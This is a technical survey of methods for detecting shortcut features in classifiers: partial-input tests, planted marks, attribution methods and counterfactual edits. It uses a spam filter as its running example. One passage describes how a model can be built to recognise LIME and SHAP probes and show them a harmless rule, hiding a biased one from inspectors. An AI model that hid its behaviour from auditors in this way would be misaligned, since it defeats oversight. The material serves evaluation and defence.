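A good score in a partial-input test shows that a proxy predicts the label, but not that a model given the full input relies on it. To test reliance separately, Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers on TruthfulQA, each using a different language model to represent the text, and tested them on 131 new pairs of answers with the cues reversed, so that the false answer was longer and had the negations and hedges. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B picked the true answer in 26.7% of these pairs, compared with 63.4% of 131 pairs written without regard to the cues. The one based on BGE-Multi-Gemma2 scored 63.4% on the reversed pairs and 64.1% on the others. Apparently only the first had come to rely on the cues, though both were trained on the same data.

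The two sets of pairs cover different topics, so the comparison is not exact. But the researchers also retrained the Llama-based classifier on 476 TruthfulQA pairs after removing those that most reinforced the cues. Its score on the reversed pairs rose to 45.0%, compared with 24.2% after training on 476 randomly chosen pairs. The cues seem to be the only plausible explanation for the difference.

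Strong language models make partial-input tests harder to interpret because they can often work out what is missing. If the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, the question is probably about recycling. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only the answer options from several benchmarks and took a majority vote, which was correct on 83% of TruthfulQA questions. It also asked the models to guess each question, and another model judged whether the guess matched the real one. A correct answer counted as a shortcut only if the guess did not match, which left 6%.

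That 6% probably understates how much the wording of the answers helps, because a model can guess the question correctly and still pick the answer with "not" in it. The 83% clearly overstates it. The six-property classifier's 68.9% is easier to interpret because that classifier is too simple to guess the question.

An engineer can run a test like this on a spam archive in minutes, without labeling any groups and before anyone trains the real filter. A score near chance is weaker evidence than a high score. Namjoo and colleagues warn that other features may still leak the label, and that some proxies predict it only in combination with the part of the input the test leaves out.

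### Planting a mark and counting the flips

Researchers can also plant a shortcut, so that they know what a model relies on. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital's initials, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. In one case, they put the initials on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They then trained a network on the altered data.

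To check whether the network had taken up the shortcut, they used images without the mark. They set aside those that the network already put in the marked class, added the mark to the others and counted how many moved to that class. Their spurious score is the proportion that moved:

S(c, j) = P[ f(x + c) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j ].

Here f(x) is the class that the network predicts for image x, x + c is the same image with mark c added, and j is the class that had the mark in training. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 X-rays without the initials, and the network already assigns 200 of them to the marked class. If adding the initials moves 720 of the remaining 800 to that class, the score is 0.9. The score excludes the 200 because they would count as hits even if the network ignored the initials.

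Adebayo and colleagues treated a network as reliant on a mark if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three marks. They wanted clear-cut cases for checking whether explanation methods could find a planted shortcut. The lower cut-off would be far too high for a spam filter. If a trivial edit gets 8% of blocked messages through, the filter counts as clean, but a spammer who sends a million such messages gets 80,000 of them delivered.

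Planting a mark shows only what a training procedure can learn, so it can't tell an engineer which features an existing filter uses. The engineer could still use it to check other tests, for example by putting a nonsense word into the legitimate training mail and seeing whether those tests find it.

An insertion test also counts flips, but it doesn't require planting a shortcut. The engineer adds a feature to inputs that lack it and counts how often the prediction changes to the class associated with that feature. For a spam filter, the engineer adds business words to spam that the filter catches and counts how many messages it now lets through. Nothing else about the messages changes, so the result can't be due to more careful senders, as it could be in the group test. The fraction that gets through is also the success rate of a spammer who makes that one change. Of the tests described here,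 this one is the closest to what an attacker does.

### Photographs of the proxy alone

A feature is harder to add cleanly to a photograph than to an email, because a pasted bird feeder may leave hard edges or odd lighting that could also affect the prediction. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, therefore looked for real photographs that showed a proxy without the object it usually accompanies. In ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they found 322 proxies that appeared to trigger a class by themselves. Bird feeders led networks to predict "hummingbird", and graffiti led them to predict "freight car". They collected 75 photographs for each of 100 of these proxies and named the collection Spurious ImageNet.

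A proxy can have this effect even if most images of its class lack it. About 15% of the hummingbird training images show a feeder and another 15% show part of one, but hummingbird feeders appear in no other class. Four networks classified photographs of bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

Neuhaus and colleagues also call their measure a spurious score, but it is an AUC and a high value is good. For hummingbirds, it is the chance that a network gives the "hummingbird" class a higher probability for a random photograph of a hummingbird than for a random photograph of a feeder alone. A network that doesn't rely on feeders should score 1. These are some of the averages over all 100 proxies.

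| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained to resist small pixel changes | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 |

ViT-B was less accurate than the first ConvNeXt-L but less easily fooled. ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with many more classes, including one for bird feeders, so a network trained on it has a better answer available than "hummingbird". A ConvNeXt-L trained only on ImageNet-21k scored highest, at 0.943. But training on it first did little to reduce reliance on some proxies, such as the American flag, which still made networks answer "flagpole".

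The researchers kept a photograph only if at least two of four networks had already predicted the missing object. This selection puts those four networks at a disadvantage, and it means the scores don't show how often an ordinary picture of a feeder fools a network. The ResNet-50 in the table was one of the four, but a similar network that wasn't used in the selection scored almost as badly, at 0.651. The selection matters less to a defender, because attackers also keep only the inputs that work.

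Three of the same researchers later applied the idea to models that answer questions about images. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched a huge collection of web images for photographs that led a model to answer that an absent object was present. Its benchmark includes 1,341 of these photographs, all of which had fooled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL. PaliGemma 2 3B correctly answered "no" for 40.9% of them and GPT-4o-mini for 76.7%. PaliGemma had scored 97.3% on an older benchmark of the same ability. Photographs that fool one model thus often fool others, so an attacker without access to the target could use their own model to find them.

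Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from a model's mistakes instead of a list of proxies. They took 11,225 image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and had GPT-4o and human reviewers pick out errors that a misleading feature seemed to explain, such as an umbrella that might suggest rain on a sunny day. They then generated images with and without the suspect feature and kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 percentage points or more.

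On the 124 original questions, 15 models scored between 15% and 38%, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Some of that gap arises because the original questions were chosen from those GPT-4o had got wrong. On the generated images that included the misleading feature, the best model, o4-mini, scored 51%, compared with 82% on ordinary questions. Warning GPT-4o about misleading features raised its score on the original questions from 16% to 42%, which is about what guessing would give. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier.

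### Flips and prices

An insertion test doesn't measure how much money or effort an attacker needs to make the change, so ranking features by flip rate can mislead an engineer just as ranking them by weight can. An engineer who runs these tests should therefore record an estimate of that money or effort next to each flip rate. They should also read some of the altered messages, because a sales pitch buried under ten pages of meeting minutes might pass the filter but no longer persuade anyone to buy.

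## Feature attribution and what it misses

An insertion test can only check features that someone has thought to insert. Feature attribution takes a single prediction and divides the credit for it among the parts of the input, such as the words of an email or the pixels of an X-ray. If most of the credit for letting a spam message through goes to the word "invoice", an engineer may have found a shortcut they hadn't suspected. Researchers have planted shortcuts in models to test whether attribution finds them, with mixed results.

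### Four ways to divide the credit

Let f(x) be a model's score for an input x with features x₁, x₂ and so on. The simplest attribution is the input gradient, ∂f/∂xⱼ, which is how fast the score changes when feature j changes slightly.

Gradients mislead when a feature has already had its full effect. Suppose a filter adds one point for each business word, up to two points. In a message with five business words, adding or removing one doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero even though the words added two points.

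Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline input b, such as an empty message or a black image, and moving in a straight line to the real input. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα.

In the example, the gradient is 1 from zero words to two and 0 from two to five. The average is 0.4, so the attribution is 5 × 0.4 = 2, as it should be. The attributions for all the features add up to f(x) − f(b).

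LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting random words, and records the model's score for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum g to those scores by minimising

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g).

Here z is an altered copy, π(z) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated fits. The fitted weights are the attributions.

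Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For a model with M features, the value for feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and j) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and f(S) is the average score when only the features in S are known. In other words, reveal the features one at a time, note how much the score changes when feature j appears, and average over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that no other way of dividing the credit into a sum meets three conditions. The credits must add up to the difference between the score and the average score, missing features must get none, and a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Since M features have 2ᴹ sets, exact calculation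 is usually impractical. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP is a family of approximations, one of which fits a weighted sum as LIME does but with a particular choice of π.

### One email under the two-feature filter

The two-feature spam filter from earlier has weights of 3 for sender reputation and 1 for business words. If the average message has a reputation of 1 and two business words, the average score is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. A spam message with a reputation of 0 and no business words scores 0, and the filter blocks it.

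The features can be revealed in two orders. If reputation comes first, the expected score falls from 5 to 2, and then the business words take it to 0. If the business words come first, it falls from 5 to 3 and then to 0. Reputation accounts for −3 and the business words for −2 in both orders, so these are their Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee show that in any weighted sum of independent features, each feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference you get from its value minus its average.

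| Feature | Weight | Distance from average | Shapley value | Cost of faking | Weight²/cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender reputation | 3 | −1 | −3 | 90 | 0.1 |
| Business words | 1 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

The attribution is correct, since reputation was the main reason for the low score. But a spammer who wants the next message to get through will add business words, because they are much easier to fake than reputation. The Shapley formula doesn't account for how hard a feature is to fake.

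The ranking also changes from one message to the next. If the same message had come from a sender of average reputation, reputation would have had a Shapley value of 0, even with the same weight and the same cost to fake. For a weighted sum, an engineer can recover the weight by dividing a nonzero Shapley value by the feature's distance from its average, and then combine the weight with the cost. This doesn't work for a neural network, which has no single weight for each feature.

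The calculation assumed that reputation and business words are independent, which they are not in real mail. Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the average score of inputs that share the known features, so a feature the model doesn't use can get a nonzero value if it is correlated with one the model does use. Suppose a different filter scores messages at three times their reputation and ignores business words, and messages without business words have an average reputation of 0.5. Learning first that a message has no business words lowers its expected score from 3 to 1.5. Learning this after the reputation changes nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives business words a Shapley value of −0.75. Approximations that assume independence avoid this by filling in the unknown features from other messages, but they run the model on combinations that may never occur in real mail.

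### Looking for planted marks

Adebayo and colleagues tested four kinds of attribution map on their networks with a planted hospital tag, stripes or blur, and on clean networks. Two of the methods were input gradients and integrated gradients. The third, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of an image, and the fourth, guided backpropagation, drops negative signals while tracing the score back through the network. They compared maps using an index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

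The study used three measures of reliability. The known-signal measure takes a marked image and compares the map from a network that relies on the mark with an ideal map that highlights only the mark. The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps that reliant and clean networks produce for unmarked images. If these look alike, an engineer who doesn't know about the mark will see nothing wrong. The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of marked images, and one version compares the clean network's map with the ideal one. These are the similarities to the ideal map for the hospital tag.

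| Method | Hands, reliant network | Hands, clean network | Dogs, reliant network | Dogs, clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag in networks that relied on it, which could support an existing suspicion, but they also highlighted it in networks that did not. For dogs, the gradient map was closer to the ideal map for the clean network than for the reliant one. For the blur, the methods failed even when the researchers knew what to look for, with similarity to the ideal map between 0.13 and 0.21 on the hand X-rays.

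Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the maps don't reveal a tag or stripes that nobody suspects, but their figures support this less clearly. For three of the methods, the maps of reliant and clean networks differed on unmarked hand X-rays, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own scale. But an engineer usually has just one network, and maps can differ between networks for harmless reasons. *Signal or noise?*, a study of classifiers for heart traces, found an average correlation of only 0.52 between attribution maps from copies of the same model trained from different random starting points.

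Adebayo and colleagues also tested two methods that don't divide credit among pixels. In concept activation, the engineer collects images that show a concept, such as a hospital tag, and measures whether a class becomes more likely when the network's internal activations move toward those the images produce. This detected the tag and the stripes without false alarms on clean networks, but was less reliable at detecting the blur. It also worked only if the engineer tested for the right concept. Scores for parts of the hand didn't reveal that the network relied on a tag. The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction, so the engineer has to start from a marked image and notice that the top-ranked images have the mark too.

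Researchers asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants that the classifier might rely on spurious signals. These are the median answers.

| Shown to participants | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
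| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Participants tended to reject the reliant model only when they had both a warning and concept activation scores, and only when the signal was visible. Without a warning, explanations raised some doubt about the reliant model, lowering its median from 4 to 3, but the influential training images raised the same doubt about the clean model. Half of the participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, so specialists might do better.

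### Information that people can't see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut even if people miss it. They also criticised the similarity measures. In a toy task, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, while perfect maps scored 1.000.

Their alternative uses a classifier instead of a person to judge whether an explanation came from a reliant network. For each of three planted marks, they trained 100 reliant and 100 clean networks on simple pictures of shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the remaining 60, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. With integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes and at least 98.7% of the time on three-dimensional ones. On the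 three-dimensional shapes, it was almost as accurate for unmarked images from classes that the mark had never accompanied, where the maps show nothing obvious to a person. Concept extraction, a relative of the one method that had helped Adebayo and colleagues' participants, mostly did worst, at 57% to 74%.

This shows that the maps contain information about reliance, but it doesn't give an engineer a way to find unknown shortcuts. The detector learned from networks with the same planted mark as the test networks, so anyone building one must already suspect a particular mark and train many networks with it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposes a test that takes less work but also requires a suspected attribute. The engineer trains one classifier to recognise that attribute and checks whether it ranks regions of the image in the same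 order as the model under test.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) avoids this requirement for models that take both an image and text by looking for an unusual split of credit between the two. A planted mark in the image raised the image's average share from 39.6% to 74.9%, and a planted line of text raised the text's share from 41.2% to 72.9%. At a strict threshold, the method flagged all cases with image shortcuts and 73.8% of those with text shortcuts, with no false alarms on the clean inputs tested. A looser threshold caught 81.0% of the text shortcuts, with false-alarm rates of 4.4% and 6.7% on the two datasets. However, a suspicious split doesn't identify the feature, and the method can't be used on a spam filter that reads only text, because there is no second input to share the credit.

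### Marks that stand out

Attribution may highlight a mark just because it is conspicuous. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs. They added a translucent watermark to 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, to half of each, or to none. Networks trained on the uneven watermarks came to rely on them. Their AUC was 0.92 on photos with the same correlation but 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on evenly spread watermarks scored 0.89 on both.

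Five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, gave the watermarked area about twice the average credit whenever a watermark was present. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 61% to 70% of the variation in this credit, while whether the network was trained on uneven or even watermarks explained just 2% to 3%.

The methods attributed even more importance to watermarks in networks that had never seen one during training. This is partly justified, because watermarks did affect those networks' output. Their AUC fell from 0.90 on clean photographs to 0.85 when watermarks appeared mostly on dogs. The comparison between networks trained with unevenly and evenly distributed watermarks is stronger evidence against attribution, because those two groups clearly differed in how much they relied on the watermark.

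Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright ones had low numbers, and trained new networks. The pictures were unchanged, but under two of the methods the watermark now lowered the area's credit instead of raising it. A possible reason is that the formula for integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, so a pixel whose value is close to a baseline of zero gets little credit whatever it shows. Distance from the baseline also affects the attributions of words, as it did in the spam example.

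Clark and colleagues count it as an error when attribution credits a feature that carries no information about the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* similarly criticizes SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients for crediting suppressors, which are features that don't correlate with the label but help a model interpret another feature. For a defender, crediting suppressors is often right, because the model does use them. Suppose a filter adds points for business words, which suggest that a message is legitimate. Long messages contain more of these words simply because they are long, so the filter subtracts points for length. Length alone might not predict spam at all, but a spammer can still raise the score by shortening the message.

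The evidence is less clear on whether a map can reveal a mark that the image doesn't contain. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to label images "automobile" when they had a white square in the corner. Grad-CAM, a method that averages gradients over large parts of the network, peaked at that corner in 92% of clean images, and a plain gradient map did so in 56%. But in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), Grad-CAM failed to reveal a planted patch that signalled "sheep" when applied to a misclassified image without the patch. The white square may be an easy case, since the network could learn to check one fixed place. However, Clark and colleagues also put their watermark in a fixed place, and the five methods they tested gave that place only average importance when the watermark was missing.

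### Planted words

Text should be easier, because a planted word is a separate unit that a method can rank. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted nonsense words in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The label depended on a single word in one version, on two words appearing together in another, and on the order of two words in a third. On texts with the planted words, models trained on the altered data were almost always right, while models trained on the original data were right half the time, no better than guessing. The researchers were therefore confident that the planted words mattered most to the models trained on the altered data, and they checked how often each method ranked those words at the top.

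Single words were easy to find, which is encouraging if the concern is a word like "invoice", but ordered pairs were harder. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022), a Google blog post about the same work, gives results for BERT on short film reviews.

| Method | Share of top-ranked words that were planted |
|---|---|
| Gradient, by size | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 |
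| Gradient times input | 0.31 |

The best and worst methods use the same gradient but reduce it to one number in different ways. A text model represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list. Taking the overall size of that list worked perfectly here, while multiplying it by the word's own numbers mostly failed. However, the size is never negative, so it shows that a word matters but not which label it favours.

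No method was best in every case. One that worked for BERT could fail for an LSTM, an older type of network. Results also depended on text length and the placeholder LIME used for deleted words. An engineer doesn't know in advance what kind of shortcut a filter has learned, so they can't tell which method to trust. Bastings and colleagues suggest planting a shortcut of the suspected kind and choosing the method that finds it.

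Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a stricter test in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, which a method would fail if it gave credit to every name. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on film reviews in which certain actors' names were associated with good or bad reviews. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, but accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the researchers swapped in the name of the actor associated with bad ones. They compared the credit each attribution method gave this name with the credit it gave a random name in the same place. LIME separated the two better than integrated gradients did, but it needed 3,000 altered copies of each review. A new method, which traces the output of certain parts of the network back to individual words, separated them about as well as LIME and needed only one run of the model.

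### What the mathematics rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves limits on attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get on its own.

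Suppose two filters score messages only by their number of business words. Both give a message with three business words a score of 5, and both have an average score of 4 over all mail. Because the attribution methods are complete, they must assign the whole difference, 5 − 4 = 1, to this one feature in both filters. But one filter might give the same score for two, three or four words, while the other might jump to 8 at the fourth. The attribution doesn't show this difference, which would matter a great deal to a spammer.

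Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of features. For any two ways a model might respond to changes in a feature near some input, there are two models, one responding each way, that have the same attribution for that feature. A test based only on the attribution therefore can't do better than random guessing in the worst case. If it has at least a 90% chance of flagging any given model that relies on the feature, it also has at least about a 90% chance of flagging some model that doesn't.

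The theorem has important exceptions:

- It requires a flexible class of models, such as neural networks. For a weighted sum, all the usual methods recover the model's behaviour.
- It doesn't cover plain gradients, which are reliable for sufficiently small changes, or LIME.
- It applies to features that can take many values, so it doesn't cover the simple presence or absence of a word.

It also describes the worst case, and ordinary training might never produce the models on which attribution fails. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could identify the features to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The image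 result matters less for shortcuts, because the researchers treated each pixel as a feature, and a hospital tag covers many pixels.

Even when features are just the presence or absence of words, a word's attribution may not match the effect of editing it. Suppose a filter passes any message that contains "invoice" or "agenda", and a message contains both. With an empty message as the baseline, each word gets a Shapley value of one half, but deleting either one alone doesn't change the filter's decision. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for each feature can't describe even some very simple functions when a group of features works together, and proposes scoring groups instead.

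Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on a precise question and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change by a larger fraction than the feature does, then by their formula five random trials would detect such an effect 92% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features by their estimate.

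### Models built to look innocent

The models discussed so far were not designed to hide anything, but a company selling a classifier might want to conceal which features it uses. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial inputs, which often look unlike real ones. The researchers trained a detector to spot such inputs, then built a model that applies a biased rule to inputs that look real and a harmless rule to those that look artificial. The explanations then mostly describe the harmless rule.

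Their experiments used data on criminal defendants, crime in US communities and German loan applicants, and the biased rule used only race or only gender. When the harmless rule used a single innocent feature, LIME ranked that feature first for every test case in the two crime datasets and for 91% of the loan applicants. SHAP ranked it first for 84% of the defendants, 100% of the communities and 85% of the loan applicants.

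The models built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the biased rule on all the test data, but those built to fool SHAP matched it on only 75% to 91%. Disguises designed for LIME didn't work on SHAP. The method depends on the detector being able to distinguish artificial inputs from real ones. When it couldn't, both LIME and SHAP correctly ranked race as the most important feature.

An engineer who trains a spam filter in-house has little reason to worry about this kind of disguise, since nothing in the experiments suggests that ordinary training produces it. Someone buying a filter should not accept LIME or SHAP explanations as proof that it ignores a feature. An insertion test with believable office talk is a safer check, because if the altered messages look like real mail, a filter disguised in this way should treat them as it treats real mail.

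## Editing the input to test what the model uses

A more direct way to find out whether a filter uses business words is to edit them out of a message and see what happens. Suppose a filter gives a genuine email a 95% probability of being legitimate. An engineer changes "the invoice is attached" to "what you owe us for March is below", which means the same but lacks the telltale word, and the probability falls to 80%. The engineer repeats this for many emails and averages the change:

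Δp = p(legitimate | edited email) − p(legitimate | original email).

This is a counterfactual test, so the edit should change one feature without changing the true label. When the edit removes a feature, as here, the test is a removal test. As in an insertion test, the engineer compares each email with an edited copy of itself, so the result can't be explained by some senders being more careful than others.

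An average change is less informative than a count of flipped decisions. A Δp of −15 points could mean that every email lost 15 points and the filter still blocked none of them, or that 15 in 100 went from certain acceptance to certain rejection.

### Edits by hand

Early collections of edited text changed the true label and kept the proxies unchanged. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers 65 cents per review to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. The rewritten reviews kept the same genres, actors and plots. A linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews was 80% accurate on other original reviews but 51% accurate on rewritten ones, no better than guessing. BERT's accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%.

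The linear classifier had learned to treat words such as "romantic" and "horror" as signs of good and bad reviews, so proxies probably caused part of its drop in accuracy. But some workers had reversed a review's sentiment by making it sarcastic, and a classifier that only weighs individual words would miss the sarcasm even if it used no proxies.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make similar edits to examples from ten datasets. Each edit usually took one to three minutes. The researchers measured consistency, the share of cases in which a model labels the original and all its edited versions correctly. On film reviews, BERT scored 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the edits, with a consistency of 77.8%. People did about equally well on the originals and the edits. Gardner and colleagues warn that a low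 score reveals a problem but a high score doesn't rule one out, because experts can write only a few of the possible edits.

An attacker does the opposite of what these editors do. A spammer still sends spam but changes the features that signal spam, so a defender needs edits that change a proxy and preserve the label. Writing these edits by hand is tedious, and someone first has to decide which proxies to edit.

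Language models have reduced the work of writing these edits. Machine-written edits in *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) were better training data than edits written by crowdworkers in most tests on new kinds of text. One possible reason is that workers looking for the smallest edit may change only a few of the features that matter, a problem noted in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021).

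Choosing the proxies is harder to automate. *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues, 2023) masks the words of an input one at a time, least important first according to integrated gradients, until the model's answer changes. It treats the words still visible just before the change as the suspected trigger, then checks whether the model does worse than usual on data from another source when the trigger is present. This method found known shortcuts, such as "never" as a sign of contradiction, and new ones, such as "soon" as a sign that two sentences are unrelated. But it can find only particular words, so it would miss the word-overlap shortcut that HANS tests.

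### How UNMASK finds and tests a shortcut

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated the whole process. Its main test used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

GPT-4o was first shown batches of training examples without their labels and asked for surface patterns that shouldn't matter to the task. For each pattern, it wrote a line of code that returns true or false for any example. One rule returns true if the second sentence contains a word from a list of negations. Because the rules are code, a computer can check every training example for each pattern without manual labelling.

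GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each pattern's rule matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty rules. After removing duplicates and rules that still didn't work, the researchers had 172 patterns. They used 70% of the examples to test each pattern for a correlation with a label, correcting for the number of tests, and required the correlation to reappear in the other 30%. They measured its strength by the odds ratio, the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. They kept ten patterns, chosen for a mixture of strength, frequency and precision.

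The earlier steps didn't use the classifier under test. The researchers next took examples that contained a pattern but didn't have the label it usually signals, and checked whether the classifier gave them that label unusually often. This is a version of the group test, so something that accompanies the pattern might be causing the errors.

Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o edit examples to remove each pattern that passed, while preserving the relationship between the sentences. They used the rule to confirm that the pattern was gone. Qwen then labelled the edited pair without seeing the intended answer, and if its label didn't match that answer, GPT-4o tried again with feedback. They counted a pattern as used if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than 3 points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

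One full run on MNLI cost about $10 in model fees. Kaushik and colleagues had spent $10,778 on their film reviews and a similar set of sentence pairs.

### Same correlation, different models

Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, then tested both. RoBERTa has a similar design to BERT but had already learned from much more text. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Here are five of the ten patterns, with the average change in BERT's probability when the edit removed each one.

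| Pattern | Label it suggests | Odds ratio | Change for BERT, in points | Counted as used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Implies | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradicts | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
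| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The strength of the correlation was a poor guide to use. Shared words had one of the weaker correlations and the largest effect.

BERT may well use the pattern in the last row, although Ravuru and Srivastava present that row as the best evidence that a model can ignore a strong correlation. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, more than removing some of the patterns that passed the test. The result fell well short of significance (p = 0.11) because the pattern is rare and only 27 edited pairs were available. By the researchers' own calculation, a test that small had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

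The third row is better evidence. Both models learned from the same data, so the correlation was identical, and the researchers tested both on the same 78 edited pairs. BERT's probability fell clearly, while RoBERTa's hardly moved (p = 0.91). Counting labels in the training data could not have revealed this difference. The group test, which flagged all ten patterns for RoBERTa, did not reveal it either.

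### When no feature passes

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the process on two sets of film reviews. Its candidate patterns, such as the presence of "terrible" or "superb", correlated strongly with the label. Thirteen of the twenty patterns occurred often enough to test on BERT, and none of those passed. The average change was 0.3 points on one dataset and 0.7 on the other.

The researchers had expected this, because sentiment words are real evidence of sentiment. But Haraguchi and colleagues had flagged "worst" and "Excellent" as shortcuts in a sentiment model. The model scored 25 points lower than usual on product reviews containing "worst", apparently because it relied on that one strong word and didn't account for the rest of a mixed review.

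Different models and data may explain part of the disagreement, but the tests also measure different things. An edit that removes "terrible" from a negative review has to leave the review negative, so other negative words remain for the model to use. The result shows that BERT didn't need any one group of words, but not what would happen if someone added "superb" to a negative review.

### From edits to a fairer classifier

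The researchers then applied UNMASK to CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. UNMASK found ten patterns, six of which contain words for demographic groups. Removing a pattern lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 percentage points, and all ten patterns counted as used by both models.

Since each rule can sort the training data by itself, the researchers used the rules to build balanced groups of comments and retrained only the last layer of BERT on them. Worst-group accuracy, over 16 groups formed by label and demographic identity, rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

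This shows that the rules are useful, but it is weak evidence on whether the edits were needed. The 71.8% comes from the nine patterns that also passed a stricter test, in which the edit removed one pattern and kept the others. Using all ten patterns gave 70.7%, and the difference is well within the variation between training runs. Groups based on single words that correlated with the label gave 68.2% after the same statistical filter. With a different retraining method, a plain list of correlated words did better than UNMASK's rules, 69.3% to 66.0%.

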